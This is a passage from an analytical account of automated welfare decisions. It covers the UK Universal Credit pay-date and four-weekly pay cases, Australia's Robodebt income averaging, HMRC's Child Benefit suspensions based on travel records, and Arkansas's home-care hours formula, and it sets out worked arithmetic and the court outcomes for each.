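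Staff at first made the adjustments by hand. From August 2021 the software could identify double wages automatically, but the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), the charity that represented three of the four women, kept hearing from claimants whose double wages the software had missed. Claire Hall suggests in *UC, wages and monthly assessment periods now* that the software may work less well when moving the second wage forward than when moving the first one back. Staff apparently still had to apply some corrections themselves. Even so, the department found a remedy within five months of the judgment, without the rebuild its witnesses had described.

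The new rule covered only assessment periods that began on or after 16 November 2020. When the minister Will Quince was asked whether people would be repaid for earlier losses, he replied that the judgment did not require the department to apply the new arrangements retrospectively (UK Parliament, *Parliamentary Written Question*, 2020).

A hospital records assistant in Scotland challenged this position. She had claimed on 28 January 2020, and her employer paid her on the last Wednesday of each month. In four periods she received two wages, which reduced her award to nothing. In *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023), the Upper Tribunal judge held that the old calculation was already unlawful for people in her position when the department made those decisions, and that the department had to decide her entitlement again by some lawful method. The department argued that the 2020 ruling had no legal effect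 on earlier periods, but the judge noted that the department had already overridden the computer to adjust some of Johnson's awards by hand.

That judgment settled one woman's appeal. CPAG's *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay* advises other claimants to ask the department to reconsider each old decision and then to appeal, and provides a template letter. To use it, a claimant has to know that the software got a month wrong. In a 2023 Northern Irish case summarised by Law Centre NI, the original tribunal thought the claimant was no worse off because her award merely varied. The ruling on appeal was that losing a work allowance did leave her worse off.

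### Sharon Pantellerisco and four-weekly pay

People paid every four weeks have a similar problem, but the courts have treated it very differently. A year has 13 four-week periods and 12 assessment periods, so in 11 assessment periods a claimant receives four weeks' pay, which is less than a month's worth, and in the other they receive eight weeks' pay.

Sharon Pantellerisco had four children at home and worked 16 hours a week for a carers' centre, caring for her grandmother, who had dementia. She earned the national living wage, then £8.21 an hour. The benefit cap limited her household's total benefits to £1,666.67 a month. The cap does not apply to people who earn at least the monthly equivalent of 16 hours a week at the national living wage.

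The software converts that threshold to a monthly amount by multiplying by 52 and dividing by 12:

16 × £8.21 × 52 ÷ 12 = £569.23

Pantellerisco worked exactly the required hours at the required rate. But four weeks' pay was 4 × 16 × £8.21 = £525.44, which left her £43.79 short in 11 months out of 12. According to the Court of Appeal's *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021), she lost about £490 in each of those months. That is about £5,400 a year, more than seven times Johnson's loss at 2020 rates. A colleague with the same hours and wage who was paid monthly would have lost nothing.

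In *Pantellerisco v SSWP* (2020), the High Court held the calculation irrational. Mr Justice Garnham followed the reasoning in Johnson's case, which the Court of Appeal had decided four weeks earlier. The Court of Appeal overturned his decision in October 2021, and the Supreme Court refused Pantellerisco permission to appeal in August 2022, without detailed reasons. The department can therefore lawfully keep applying the cap to people in her position, though nobody has yet tested an argument based on discrimination.

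The cases differed legally because Johnson's double wages were an accident of the banking calendar, and moving one of them restored the pattern of one wage a month on which the benefit is based. Pantellerisco received less than the threshold in most months, and the government had deliberately decided to measure money received instead of hours worked. According to Hall, the Court of Appeal saw a "real and fundamental mismatch" between her pay cycle and the monthly period, and feared that a remedy would threaten the structure of the benefit. The department had also argued that a correction would require it to predict future wages. Employers do report how often they pay each person, but the department did not use that information in its calculations.

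The ruling is defensible as a judgment about how far judges should go in redesigning a benefit, but the policy is much harder to defend, because the loss was larger than Johnson's and just as predictable. Pantellerisco could have escaped the cap by working about 17 hours and 20 minutes a week, but her grandmother's care plan specified 16 hours. She eventually found another job with the same hours and wage, with an employer who paid monthly.

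Hall describes a simple remedy that the Court of Appeal did not consider, which is to lower the threshold to the least that anyone working 16 hours a week at the living wage receives in an assessment period. At 2019 rates that would have been £525.44. Software could apply this threshold without data on anyone's pay cycle or any predictions. People paid monthly could then escape the cap by working about 14 hours and 45 minutes a week, but this seems a minor drawback.

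Four-weekly pay also affects claimants outside the cap, whose award falls sharply or disappears in the one period a year that contains two wages. In a separate case, the Upper Tribunal held that this was lawful too.

### Robodebt: a year's income spread over fortnights

Averaging earnings would have helped both Johnson and Pantellerisco, and the Act behind Universal Credit allows regulations to do this. In Australia, however, averaging went badly wrong when an agency used it to reconstruct people's past earnings.

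Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019. Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law set their entitlement fortnight by fortnight. The tax office held employers' reports of each person's pay over a longer period, often a whole tax year. Data-matching software sent letters to people whose two sets of figures disagreed. If somebody did not reply, or could not produce payslips that might be several years old, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights it covered. It then recalculated the person's benefit as if they had earned that average every fortnight, and the department demanded that they repay the difference.

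Suppose a single person without children earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and claimed unemployment benefit from January to June. They earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. If the employer's report covered the full tax year, the software would assume A$1,000 in all 26. At late-2016 rates the maximum benefit was A$528.70 a fortnight. A claimant could earn A$104 without any reduction, then lost 50 cents for each dollar up to A$254 and 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 therefore reduced the benefit by:

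0.50 × 150 + 0.60 × 746 = A$522.60

| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$528.70 | A$6.10 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,873.10 | A$79.30 |

The department would have demanded A$6,793.80 from a person who had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. It could also add a 10% recovery fee.

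Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. Someone who earned A$208 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should have lost A$52 of benefit, but an average of A$104 a fortnight would show no reduction. The large false debts fell on people who had worked for part of the year and claimed for the rest, such as students with summer jobs or casual workers between contracts. Like the pay-stub rule in Massachusetts, the method inferred a steady income from an incomplete record. Steady income was an especially poor assumption for people claiming unemployment benefit, who normally move in and out of work.

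Before the scheme, staff investigated a selection of mismatches, about 20,000 a year, and could ask employers for pay records. At its peak, the automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to find the records themselves. The UK's tax authority later put a similar burden on parents when it suspended their child benefit based on incomplete travel records.

In early 2017 ministers defended Robodebt by saying that the letters only asked people to explain a discrepancy. They cited the roughly one in five recipients who owed nothing as a sign that the process worked. But the other four-fifths included people who had never answered or no longer had their payslips, and whose debts were therefore based on averaged income. Any false debts among these were counted as correct.

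Some people got their debts overturned. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against those rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so they did not help anyone else. The Federal Court did not declare a debt of this kind invalid until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a local government worker. The government consented to the order, having already stopped raising debts on averaged income alone.

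The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging in this way was not consistent with social security law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention the problem. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding that Morrison rejected. The Commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about the scheme in 2017. It heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

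Holmes recommended that agencies using automated decisions explain them in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. These measures would probably have exposed the flaw in averaging early, since anyone who works through an example can see it. They would have helped Johnson less, because the DWP understood her problem well by the time it defended the rule in court.

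When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, covering about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund that money, drop the outstanding debts, and pay A$112 million in compensation. Split equally among the people who had paid, the compensation would be less than A$300 each, before legal costs.

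The claimants' lawyers went back to court after the Royal Commission published its evidence about what officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval, which would bring total compensation to A$587 million.

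## Incomplete travel records and the UK child benefit suspensions

In 2025 HMRC, the UK's tax authority, used Home Office travel records to look for parents who had flown out of the country and had no recorded return. It stopped their Child Benefit and asked them to prove that they still lived in the UK. By July 2026 it had accepted that about three in five of these parents were entitled to the money.

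About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, which pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child at 2026–27 rates. With some exceptions, a parent has to live in the UK to get it. HMRC checks a claim when it arrives and may then have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, so parents who emigrate without reporting it can go on receiving payments for years. HMRC estimates that it loses £270 million a year, or 2% of Child Benefit spending, to all fraud and error. It originally estimated the loss from emigration alone at between £10 million and £30 million a year.

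### From a flight record to a suspended payment

According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC began talking to the Home Office about travel data in 2021. By 2023 the two departments had settled on a law that let them share it, on condition that they started with a pilot.

HMRC sent the Home Office claimants' names, National Insurance numbers, dates of birth and addresses. The Home Office checked these against its travel records and returned the details of claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC then removed some cases without contacting anyone, such as those of people who had died, had stopped claiming or worked abroad for the government. In each remaining case, staff suspended the payments and sent a letter asking for proof of residence within a month. Parents who did not reply lost the benefit, although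 they could ask HMRC to reconsider the decision and then appeal.

The payments therefore stopped before parents knew their eligibility was in question. HMRC told the audit office that it had worked this way in similar small exercises, and that the law lets it act when a claimant's eligibility looks doubtful. It also said that staff, not software, made each decision to suspend, but a clerk with little information besides the travel record is poorly placed to correct its errors.

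The travel data came mainly from Advance Passenger Information, the details that airlines and other carriers must send the Home Office before a journey. They show who planned to travel, including people who then missed the flight. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and its data on people arriving were not on the Home Office's data-sharing systems. The matching therefore depended on carriers' lists for both departures and arrivals, and in 2024 and 2025 HMRC used only the airlines' lists. The Home Office had advised HMRC that the lists could not establish where somebody lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

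### Coming home through Dublin

Maria (not her real name) is an Italian-born British citizen who works full time in Belfast. In May 2025 she flew from Belfast to Italy for a short holiday and came home through Dublin. The Home Office had a record of her flight out but not of her return, because she landed in another country and then crossed the land border, where there are no routine passport checks. The BBC's *'Flawed' HMRC system stops hundreds of child benefit payments* explains that UK and Irish citizens can travel freely between the two countries.

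In October HMRC wrote to Maria, saying "we have no record of your return" and asking for three months of bank statements, a letter from her child's school and hospital records. She pointed out that her son had not travelled with her and had been at school, but HMRC still wanted the documents. The Belfast news site The Detail described her case in *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025), the first report of the problem.

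In 2022 Mark Toal, a health service worker in Belfast, took his family on holiday to England by way of Dublin, because it was cheaper to take a bus there and fly. The Home Office recorded their flight home from England to Dublin as a departure from the UK. Three years later HMRC asked him for the boarding passes, which he had thrown away. A family that flies from Dublin to Spain and back should not have this problem, because neither flight touches the UK and there is no departure to flag.

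Similar gaps affected people in Great Britain. Michael Boylan's family flew from London to France at Easter and came back by ferry, but the matching did not use ferry records. Simon Pilbrow, who works at Tesco, flew to Vienna and back through Heathrow in 2023, yet HMRC told him it had no record of his return. He said he was angry at "having to prove that I live in my own country". Both men spoke to the news site The Detail for its article *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

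### Wrong records and missing records

Some of the false flags came from records of departures that never happened. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, and people who booked business trips and then changed their plans. Errors like these can affect almost anyone who books a flight, and checking a second source will often reveal them.

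Nobody records a return across the Irish border, so the same people are affected every time they take that route. Toal asked whether he would have to go through the same process again whenever he flew home through Dublin.

A high overall completeness rate, like a high accuracy rate, can hide errors concentrated in one group. If 1% of travellers came home over the land border and the records missed only them, the records would be 99% complete but would show all of those people as still abroad.

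More travel data would not solve this. If returns went missing at random, a frequent traveller's other trips would often reveal the mistake, because nobody can leave the country twice without coming back in between. But a parent who always flies out of Belfast and comes home through Dublin will have a last departure with no recorded return after it. HMRC could correct this only by using other evidence, such as payroll records, or by not treating the missing return as a sign of emigration.

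### What changed after the pilot

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office sent back 4,262 matches. HMRC eventually found 2,245 of those people ineligible, about 1.1% of the sample, and cleared another 1,938, about 1% of everyone else. Nearly half of the flags HMRC investigated were wrong, despite the low false flag rate, because so few claimants were ineligible.

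A payroll check caught some of these before HMRC suspended payments. Experienced staff searched HMRC's wage records, which come from the same employer reports that feed Universal Credit, for signs that the parent had kept working in the UK. This removed 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 people and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. It estimated that the exercise would save £14 for every £1 spent, and it saw the high rate of ineligible claims as support for suspending payments immediately.

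At a workshop in May, before the rollout began in August 2025, operations, analysis and policy staff moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. HMRC had planned to use staff experienced in checking tax credits, but they were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The check does take some judgement, because a payroll entry can be a pension or come from a foreign employer. Yet by the end of October HMRC had trained its new staff to do a simpler version. It thought this version was less robust and more generous to claimants, but erring in claimants' favour seems better when deciding whose payments to stop.

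The second change was unplanned. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout used data going back five years. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched was much the same as before. Because of the longer period, parents had to find evidence of old trips, and HMRC was more likely to question a claim for a child born after the absence.

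The third change was a new letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some claimants keep their right to Child Benefit under the Withdrawal Agreement, the treaty on the UK's departure from the EU, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to confirm their cases. But HMRC sent the letter to everyone who had travelled to the area, whatever their nationality, so a British family back from a week in Spain could get questions designed for a much smaller group. The letter was 14 pages long and had 73 questions, 27 of them about the claimant's partner, while the pilot's form had 14. HMRC had not tested the new form or consulted its own customer service specialists. It could not tell the audit office how many people got the letter, but thought that most did.

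No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but HMRC did not tell it about the changes to the payroll check and the letter, and the rules did not clearly require HMRC to do so. HMRC had expected, in its assessment of the effects on different groups, that eligible parents would face only a "small additional administrational burden".

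### How many suspensions were wrong

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and 5,240 in the week of 20 October. Calls from claimants rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October. HMRC had no direct measure of how claimants were faring, and the total number of Child Benefit complaints it recorded did not rise. By February it had handled over 22,500 calls about 23,794 enquiries, nearly one call per enquiry.

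At the end of October HMRC stopped opening enquiries. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply, let them confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and ran the simpler payroll check on the cases it had already opened. That check restored payments to 5,327 families by the middle of November. By the end of December HMRC had settled 93% of the cases in which it found the claimant eligible, which left roughly a thousand eligible families waiting. It could not say how long the average family had gone without payments.

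Marks (2026), a letter from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, to Parliament's Treasury Committee, gives the results up to 27 July. HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and found about 14,400 of the claimants eligible, or 61%. In Northern Ireland it had closed all 826 cases and found 744 of the claimants eligible, or 90%. Set against the number of people who claim the benefit, the figures look like this:

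| | Northern Ireland | Rest of the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 219,000 | about 6.7 million |
| Cases closed | 826 | about 22,900 |
| Found eligible | 744 | about 13,700 |
| Share of cases found eligible | 90% | 60% |
| Wrongly suspended per 10,000 claimants | 34 | 20 |

HMRC flagged claimants in Northern Ireland only slightly more often than claimants elsewhere, but its flags there were nearly always wrong. This was hard to see in the overall numbers because Northern Ireland has about 3% of claimants.

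Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which might have been too few for the problem to show (Treasury Committee, *Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026). But 140 cases would have been enough to reveal it if anyone had counted them separately. About 64 of them would have been false flags at the pilot's overall rate, compared with about 126 at the rate HMRC later found in Northern Ireland. Even a gap half that size would have been very unlikely to arise by chance.

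The audit office reported the results in a different way, counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those that the payroll check removed. For the rollout this makes little difference, because the check came after HMRC had opened the enquiries. For the pilot it lowers the share of ineligible claimants from 61% to 54%. The audit office's figures, as of April 2026, were:

| | Pilot | Rollout |
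|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise found eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The fair comparison is therefore between 54% and 38%. The National Audit Office reports in its summary of the findings, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. That figure apparently excludes the families whom the payroll check cleared, although HMRC had stopped their payments too.

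Part of the fall from 54% to 38% may have happened because eligibility became easier to prove. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone, and the audit office agrees that this probably made the process easier. If so, some of the claimants the pilot found ineligible may have been eligible but unable to produce the paperwork. According to The Detail, about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal.

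HMRC also held a failure to reply against claimants. It had found only about 1,000 people in the rollout ineligible by the end of December, but about 9,600 by the end of February. Between those dates, Marks told MPs that some 5,600 enquiries were open because the claimants had not responded, and that HMRC deemed such people to have left the country. A failure to reply is reasonable evidence of emigration, since someone who has left may never see a letter sent to their old address. But people also fail to reply because they are ill or have moved house, and Robodebt's operators had likewise treated unanswered letters as confirming debts. By July HMRC's count had fallen to 9,300, as people who asked it to reconsider produced more evidence.

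HMRC had to correct its own figures as well. In January Marks told MPs that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 people, or 71%, as eligible. In March HMRC lowered that total to about 13,700 because it had underestimated how many of its suspensions were correct. It also raised its count of Northern Ireland cases from 346 to about 800.

### Overpayments, burdens and suspension before proof

HMRC had good reason to use travel data. It used the data to find about 9,300 people receiving money they were not entitled to, most of whom it would probably have missed otherwise, and it estimates that this saved about £60 million. That is less than half the £128 million it had expected in the first year, partly because it opened fewer enquiries than planned. The estimate works out at about £6,450 per ineligible claimant, or nearly three years' benefit for two children, so it presumably includes payments that HMRC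 thinks would otherwise have continued.

HMRC also argued that its approach was much less of a burden than asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility from time to time. The arithmetic supports this. A ten-minute form for each of 6.9 million families would take 1.15 million hours in total. If each of the 14,400 families whom HMRC wrongly suspended spent a full working day gathering documents, as Boylan's family did, they would spend about 115,000 hours, a tenth as much.

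However, the claimants objected less to being checked than to HMRC stopping their money first and then demanding evidence of things it could have looked up. Maria, Pilbrow and Toal all pointed out that HMRC's own tax records showed them working in the UK. James Willis, an engineer in Devon, lost the benefit for his two-year-old son after a short trip to Ireland for his sister's funeral. HMRC told him that restoring payments could take up to ten weeks once it had his documents. At 2026–27 rates, ten weeks' benefit for one child is £270.50. HMRC also wanted medical records, but his son had not needed a doctor for months, so Willis would have had to ask a busy surgery for what he called a pointless letter.

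HMRC also had little to gain by suspending payments at once. A month's benefit for two children is about £195. If HMRC had written first and waited a month, it would have paid the 9,300 ineligible claimants about £1.8 million more, which is 3% of the £60 million, and it could have tried to recover that money. Each month of suspension withheld about £2.8 million from the 14,400 eligible claimants. HMRC did pay this back, but a family that needs the money for food cannot always wait. Immediate suspension looks more justifiable at the pilot's rate of 61% ineligible, but roughly two of every five suspended families would still have been entitled to the money.

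By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63. It cited this and the low number of complaints as signs that claimants had not fared too badly. But parents had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, and only about one in 280 of those whose payments HMRC wrongly suspended received anything. The number of calls to HMRC's phone lines, which peaked at thousands a week, is probably a better measure of how many people were in difficulty.

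### The repairs and the results since March 2026

Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that Marks wrote to the Treasury Committee in November 2025 to apologise and set out a slower process. HMRC now gives people at least a month to show they are eligible before it suspends payments, then a further month before it considers ending the claim. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, did not object to HMRC pursuing fraud, and Marks agreed with her that it needed to do so "with more care".

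When HMRC began opening enquiries again in March 2026, it had restored the payroll check to the start of the process. The Home Office had added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to the matching, which should help families like Boylan's. HMRC also removed cases in which the child was born after the absence. It cut the first form to 18 questions or fewer, stopped asking for letters from schools and doctors, and now sends the long form only to people whose answers suggest the Withdrawal Agreement may cover them. Since April, people have been able to send evidence online.

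HMRC also stopped pursuing claimants in Northern Ireland who had travelled to the Republic. This protects Toal, whose recorded departure was a flight to Dublin, but not Maria, who left Belfast for Italy. HMRC at first excluded all claimants in Northern Ireland, but in April it brought back those who had travelled to other countries, on the grounds that they were ineligible about as often as claimants elsewhere. That may be true on average, but a trip like Maria's still leaves a recorded departure with no recorded return.

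The payroll check would now clear Maria because she has an employer. A self-employed parent who made the same trip would get a letter, since the check does not cover self-employed people or those who live on benefits. The check cleared 5,327 of the roughly 14,200 people whom HMRC had found eligible by April, or 38%, although some of the others may have confirmed by phone before HMRC checked them. The month's notice is the more important fix because it protects people whom no record can clear, as long as they get the letter and answer it. One advice group told HMRC that a month was tight because the letters could take weeks to arrive.

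By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The final ineligible share may well be higher, because in the first rollout HMRC settled most of the eligible cases months before the ineligible ones. The new checks have made the flags somewhat more accurate, though about half of the people HMRC had reached a decision on were eligible. The bigger improvement is that wrongly flagged parents now usually have to do some paperwork instead of losing several weeks' money.

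HMRC expects the new process to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government forecast in 2024. To recover some of the difference, Marks proposes searching a longer period for absences. He promises to exclude people whose absence came before they claimed, and not to investigate anyone twice over the same trip. A longer period would still mean asking more parents about trips they took years ago, for which, like Toal, they may no longer have proof.

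## The Arkansas formula for home care hours

HMRC stopped some parents' money because its travel records had gaps. Arkansas had plenty of information about the disabled people whose home care it paid for, because a nurse visited each of them and asked more than 280 questions. But the formula that set their weekly hours of care from January 2016 used only about 60 of the answers.

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for the care. The federal government and the states fund it together. Arkansas's home care programme, ARChoices, serves adults disabled or frail enough to qualify for a nursing home. The state put the average cost per person at $18,170 in the programme and $50,100 in an institution, according to *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, the charity whose lawyers fought the formula. A cut that pushed someone into a nursing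 home would therefore cost the government money too.

### From a nurse's judgement to 23 levels

Until 2013 a nurse asked roughly 30 questions and decided how many hours of home care a person needed. The state then introduced a much longer assessment, called ArPath, but nurses still chose the hours. People in the programme for the elderly could get up to 48 hours a week, and people in a separate programme for younger disabled adults could get up to 56.

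In January 2016 the state merged the two programmes. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, approved the merger on the understanding that Arkansas would use an "objective tool" to allocate hours. Nurses still assessed each person, recording diagnoses, treatments and recent symptoms, and rating how much help the person needed with daily tasks from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). Software then used a kind of flowchart to put the person in one of 23 levels, called Resource Utilization Groups, each with a set number of hours.

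Brant Fries, a health policy professor at the University of Michigan, began developing formulas like this for nursing homes in the 1980s. He is now president of interRAI, the research network that licenses the assessment. The research behind the groups indicates how much care one group needs relative to another, but each state decides how many hours to put into the calculation. Arkansas admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind its choice.

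The highest level allowed 81 hours of care a week, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it. In November only 158 people were in the 46-hour group, and most people in the programme were limited to fewer than 40 hours. Anyone who had been getting the old maximum of 56 hours was therefore very likely to lose hours, regardless of how the nurse rated them.

### What one rating can cost

Arkansas had levels of 46 and 32 hours, among others. Suppose a much simpler version of its formula gave people 46 hours if the nurse rated them 4 or higher on each of four tasks, and 32 hours otherwise. A 4 means extensive assistance and a 3 means limited assistance.

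| Person | Moving in bed | Getting on and off the toilet | Using the toilet | Eating | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 46 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 32 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 32 |

B needs nearly as much help as A but gets 14 fewer hours a week, or 728 fewer a year. B also gets no more hours than C, who needs less help with three of the four tasks.

The real formula had similar drops. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the challenge to it, found that for some people, scoring a 3 instead of a 4 on any of a handful of items reduced care by dozens of hours a month. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *When a Wildly Irrational Algorithm Makes Crucial Healthcare Decisions*, he said that a fever in the previous three days could greatly change someone's hours for the whole year.

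Fries replied that there will always be problems for people at the margin. This is true of any cut-off, but a state can choose how much a person loses by falling just short of one. It could use more levels with smaller gaps between them, or let a nurse adjust the hours of people near a cut-off.

### Tammy Dobbs and Bradley Ledgerwood

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands. After she moved to Arkansas in 2008, a nurse allotted her 56 hours of home care a week. An aide came at eight in the morning to help her out of bed, into the bathroom and through breakfast, came back at lunch, and came again in the evening to put her to bed. Dobbs then lay where the aide had left her until the next morning, 11 hours later.

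In 2016 an assessor asked the usual questions, typed in the answers and told Dobbs she would now get 32 hours. Her condition had not improved. Dobbs says neither of them seemed to understand what had happened. She had to choose between trips to church and a clean house.

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has served as an alderman in the small town of Cash, also has cerebral palsy. His mother had given up a job with the county to look after him, and the programme paid her for some of that time. According to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020), his hours also fell from 56 to 32 a week, or from eight a day to about four and a half, a cut of 43%. His family reluctantly began to discuss a nursing home.

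A departmental review in May 2016 found that roughly 4,000 people, 47% of those in the programme, had lost hours. Officials said many others had gained, but the department published no figures on the size of the gains or losses. About 100 people came to Legal Aid in a year, and most of them had been getting 40 hours or more and had lost between 20% and 60%. This group is not typical, because people with large cuts are more likely to look for a lawyer. Their losses are still consistent with the low limits on most levels, which would have hurt the people with the greatest needs most. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017) describes clients who had to sit in their own waste and go without meals.

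### The errors for diabetes and cerebral palsy

Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, sued the department in federal court in May 2016. At the trial that October, De Liban asked Fries to work out Jacobs's level himself from her answers. His result differed from that of the state's software. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that there had been a mistake and that the department would restore her hours.

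The company that ran the software had used a version of the formula that left out diabetes. Fries later reported to the state that the omission had hurt about 19% of people in the programme. He did not consider it an error, because New York used the same version, and he called the choice between the two versions very marginal. But his report found that the version with diabetes suited Arkansas slightly better.

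The other fault was an error, and the company admitted it. The software did not code cerebral palsy properly, so hundreds of people got wrong results, which mostly lowered their hours. Dobbs's hours went back up around the time this error came to light. De Liban thinks the error may be the reason, but the department did not explain the increase.

The appeals process was very unlikely to find either problem. De Liban says that at one point before the ruling, only nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won, and most of those were Legal Aid clients arguing about procedure. If the 196 were typical of the programme, the diabetes omission alone would have hurt about 37 of them. Applicants could dispute the nurse's ratings at a hearing, but the hours could be wrong even when the ratings were accurate. Senior officials testified that they could not explain the formula and knew of nobody in the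 department who could. When officials later discussed the cerebral palsy error by email, some suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object.

### Consistency between nurses

Arkansas officials defended the formula as fairer than relying on nurses, saying the old system was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A spokesperson called the new assessment "much more objective". The worry about bias is reasonable, given how caseworkers have used their discretion elsewhere, but people in the programme pointed out that the state had no evidence of it in Arkansas.

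The formula also kept a good deal of the nurses' judgement, because a nurse still chose every rating. Take person A in the simplified formula, and suppose that any nurse would rate A at 4 on each task nine times in ten, and at 3 otherwise. Two nurses would agree on any single rating 82% of the time. But all four ratings would come out as 4 only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so the two nurses would put A on different levels 45% of the time:

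2 × 0.656 × 0.344 = 0.451

Since the levels are 14 hours apart, two nurses using the formula would give A hours that differ by about 6.3 a week on average. Nurses who chose the hours themselves would treat A less consistently only if their choices differed by more than that. Someone who needs total help with everything would get the same hours from the formula every time. A formula can therefore be more consistent than nurses for most people and less consistent for those near a cut-off.

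There is little evidence on how differently two Arkansas nurses would have rated the same person. De Liban says his team saw wildly different scores for the same people in the same condition, while Fries says studies suggest this rarely happens.

Nurses can also agree with each other and be wrong, just as the software was consistent but ignored diabetes. *Calculated Need*, a 2025 report by Osman, Paul and Weil from the research group Upturn, describes a person whose pain and mobility vary from week to week. The assessment asks about help with daily tasks over the previous three days. If two nurses visit after three good days, they will agree and both miss the person's needs.

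Fries recommends that states protect people on the old system or change their hours gradually, and that they leave staff some room to adjust the formula's result. He said Arkansas had ignored this advice. Letting nurses change the hours if they recorded a reason would have given the state much of the consistency it wanted and some protection against errors in the code.

### The courts and the federal agency

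Jacobs won part of the federal case. Judge D. Price Marshall dismissed Ledgerwood's claim in July 2016 because Ledgerwood lacked standing at that point, and declined to stop the state from using the assessment, according to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). After the trial, he found that the department had not given Jacobs proper notice of why it was cutting her care, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016). He rejected her claim that the department had no ascertainable standards, meaning written standards clear enough for a person to check a decision against them.

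Marshall ordered the department to give reasons "as specific as reasonably practicable" that referred to the person's assessment, level and the formula. The department did not have to explain in full how the formula worked. It changed its notices to list the answers that had changed since the previous year, and began cutting hours again. Such a list would help somebody whose nurse had made a mistake, but it would not have helped Jacobs, because the fault was in the software. It took a trial to find that fault, and the court later awarded Jacobs's lawyers fees for 378.9 hours of work.

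Earlier that year, an Idaho court had gone further. In a case covering about 4,000 people with developmental disabilities, it held that the state's budget formula was so unreliable that using it was unconstitutional. Idaho had built the formula from only 733 of its 3,512 records because it judged the rest incomplete or unreliable.

In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others made a different argument in state court, that the department had adopted the formula without telling the public what it was changing. The 2015 rule, as published in the Arkansas Administrative Code, still required a state nurse to justify each service based on the person's needs. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld his order that November, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. On 14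 May 2018 Griffen barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the rule properly.

The department responded with an emergency rule that authorised the formula, and the legislature's council approved it the same week. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt of court. In April 2019 the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two, holding that the emergency rule had complied with Griffen's order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

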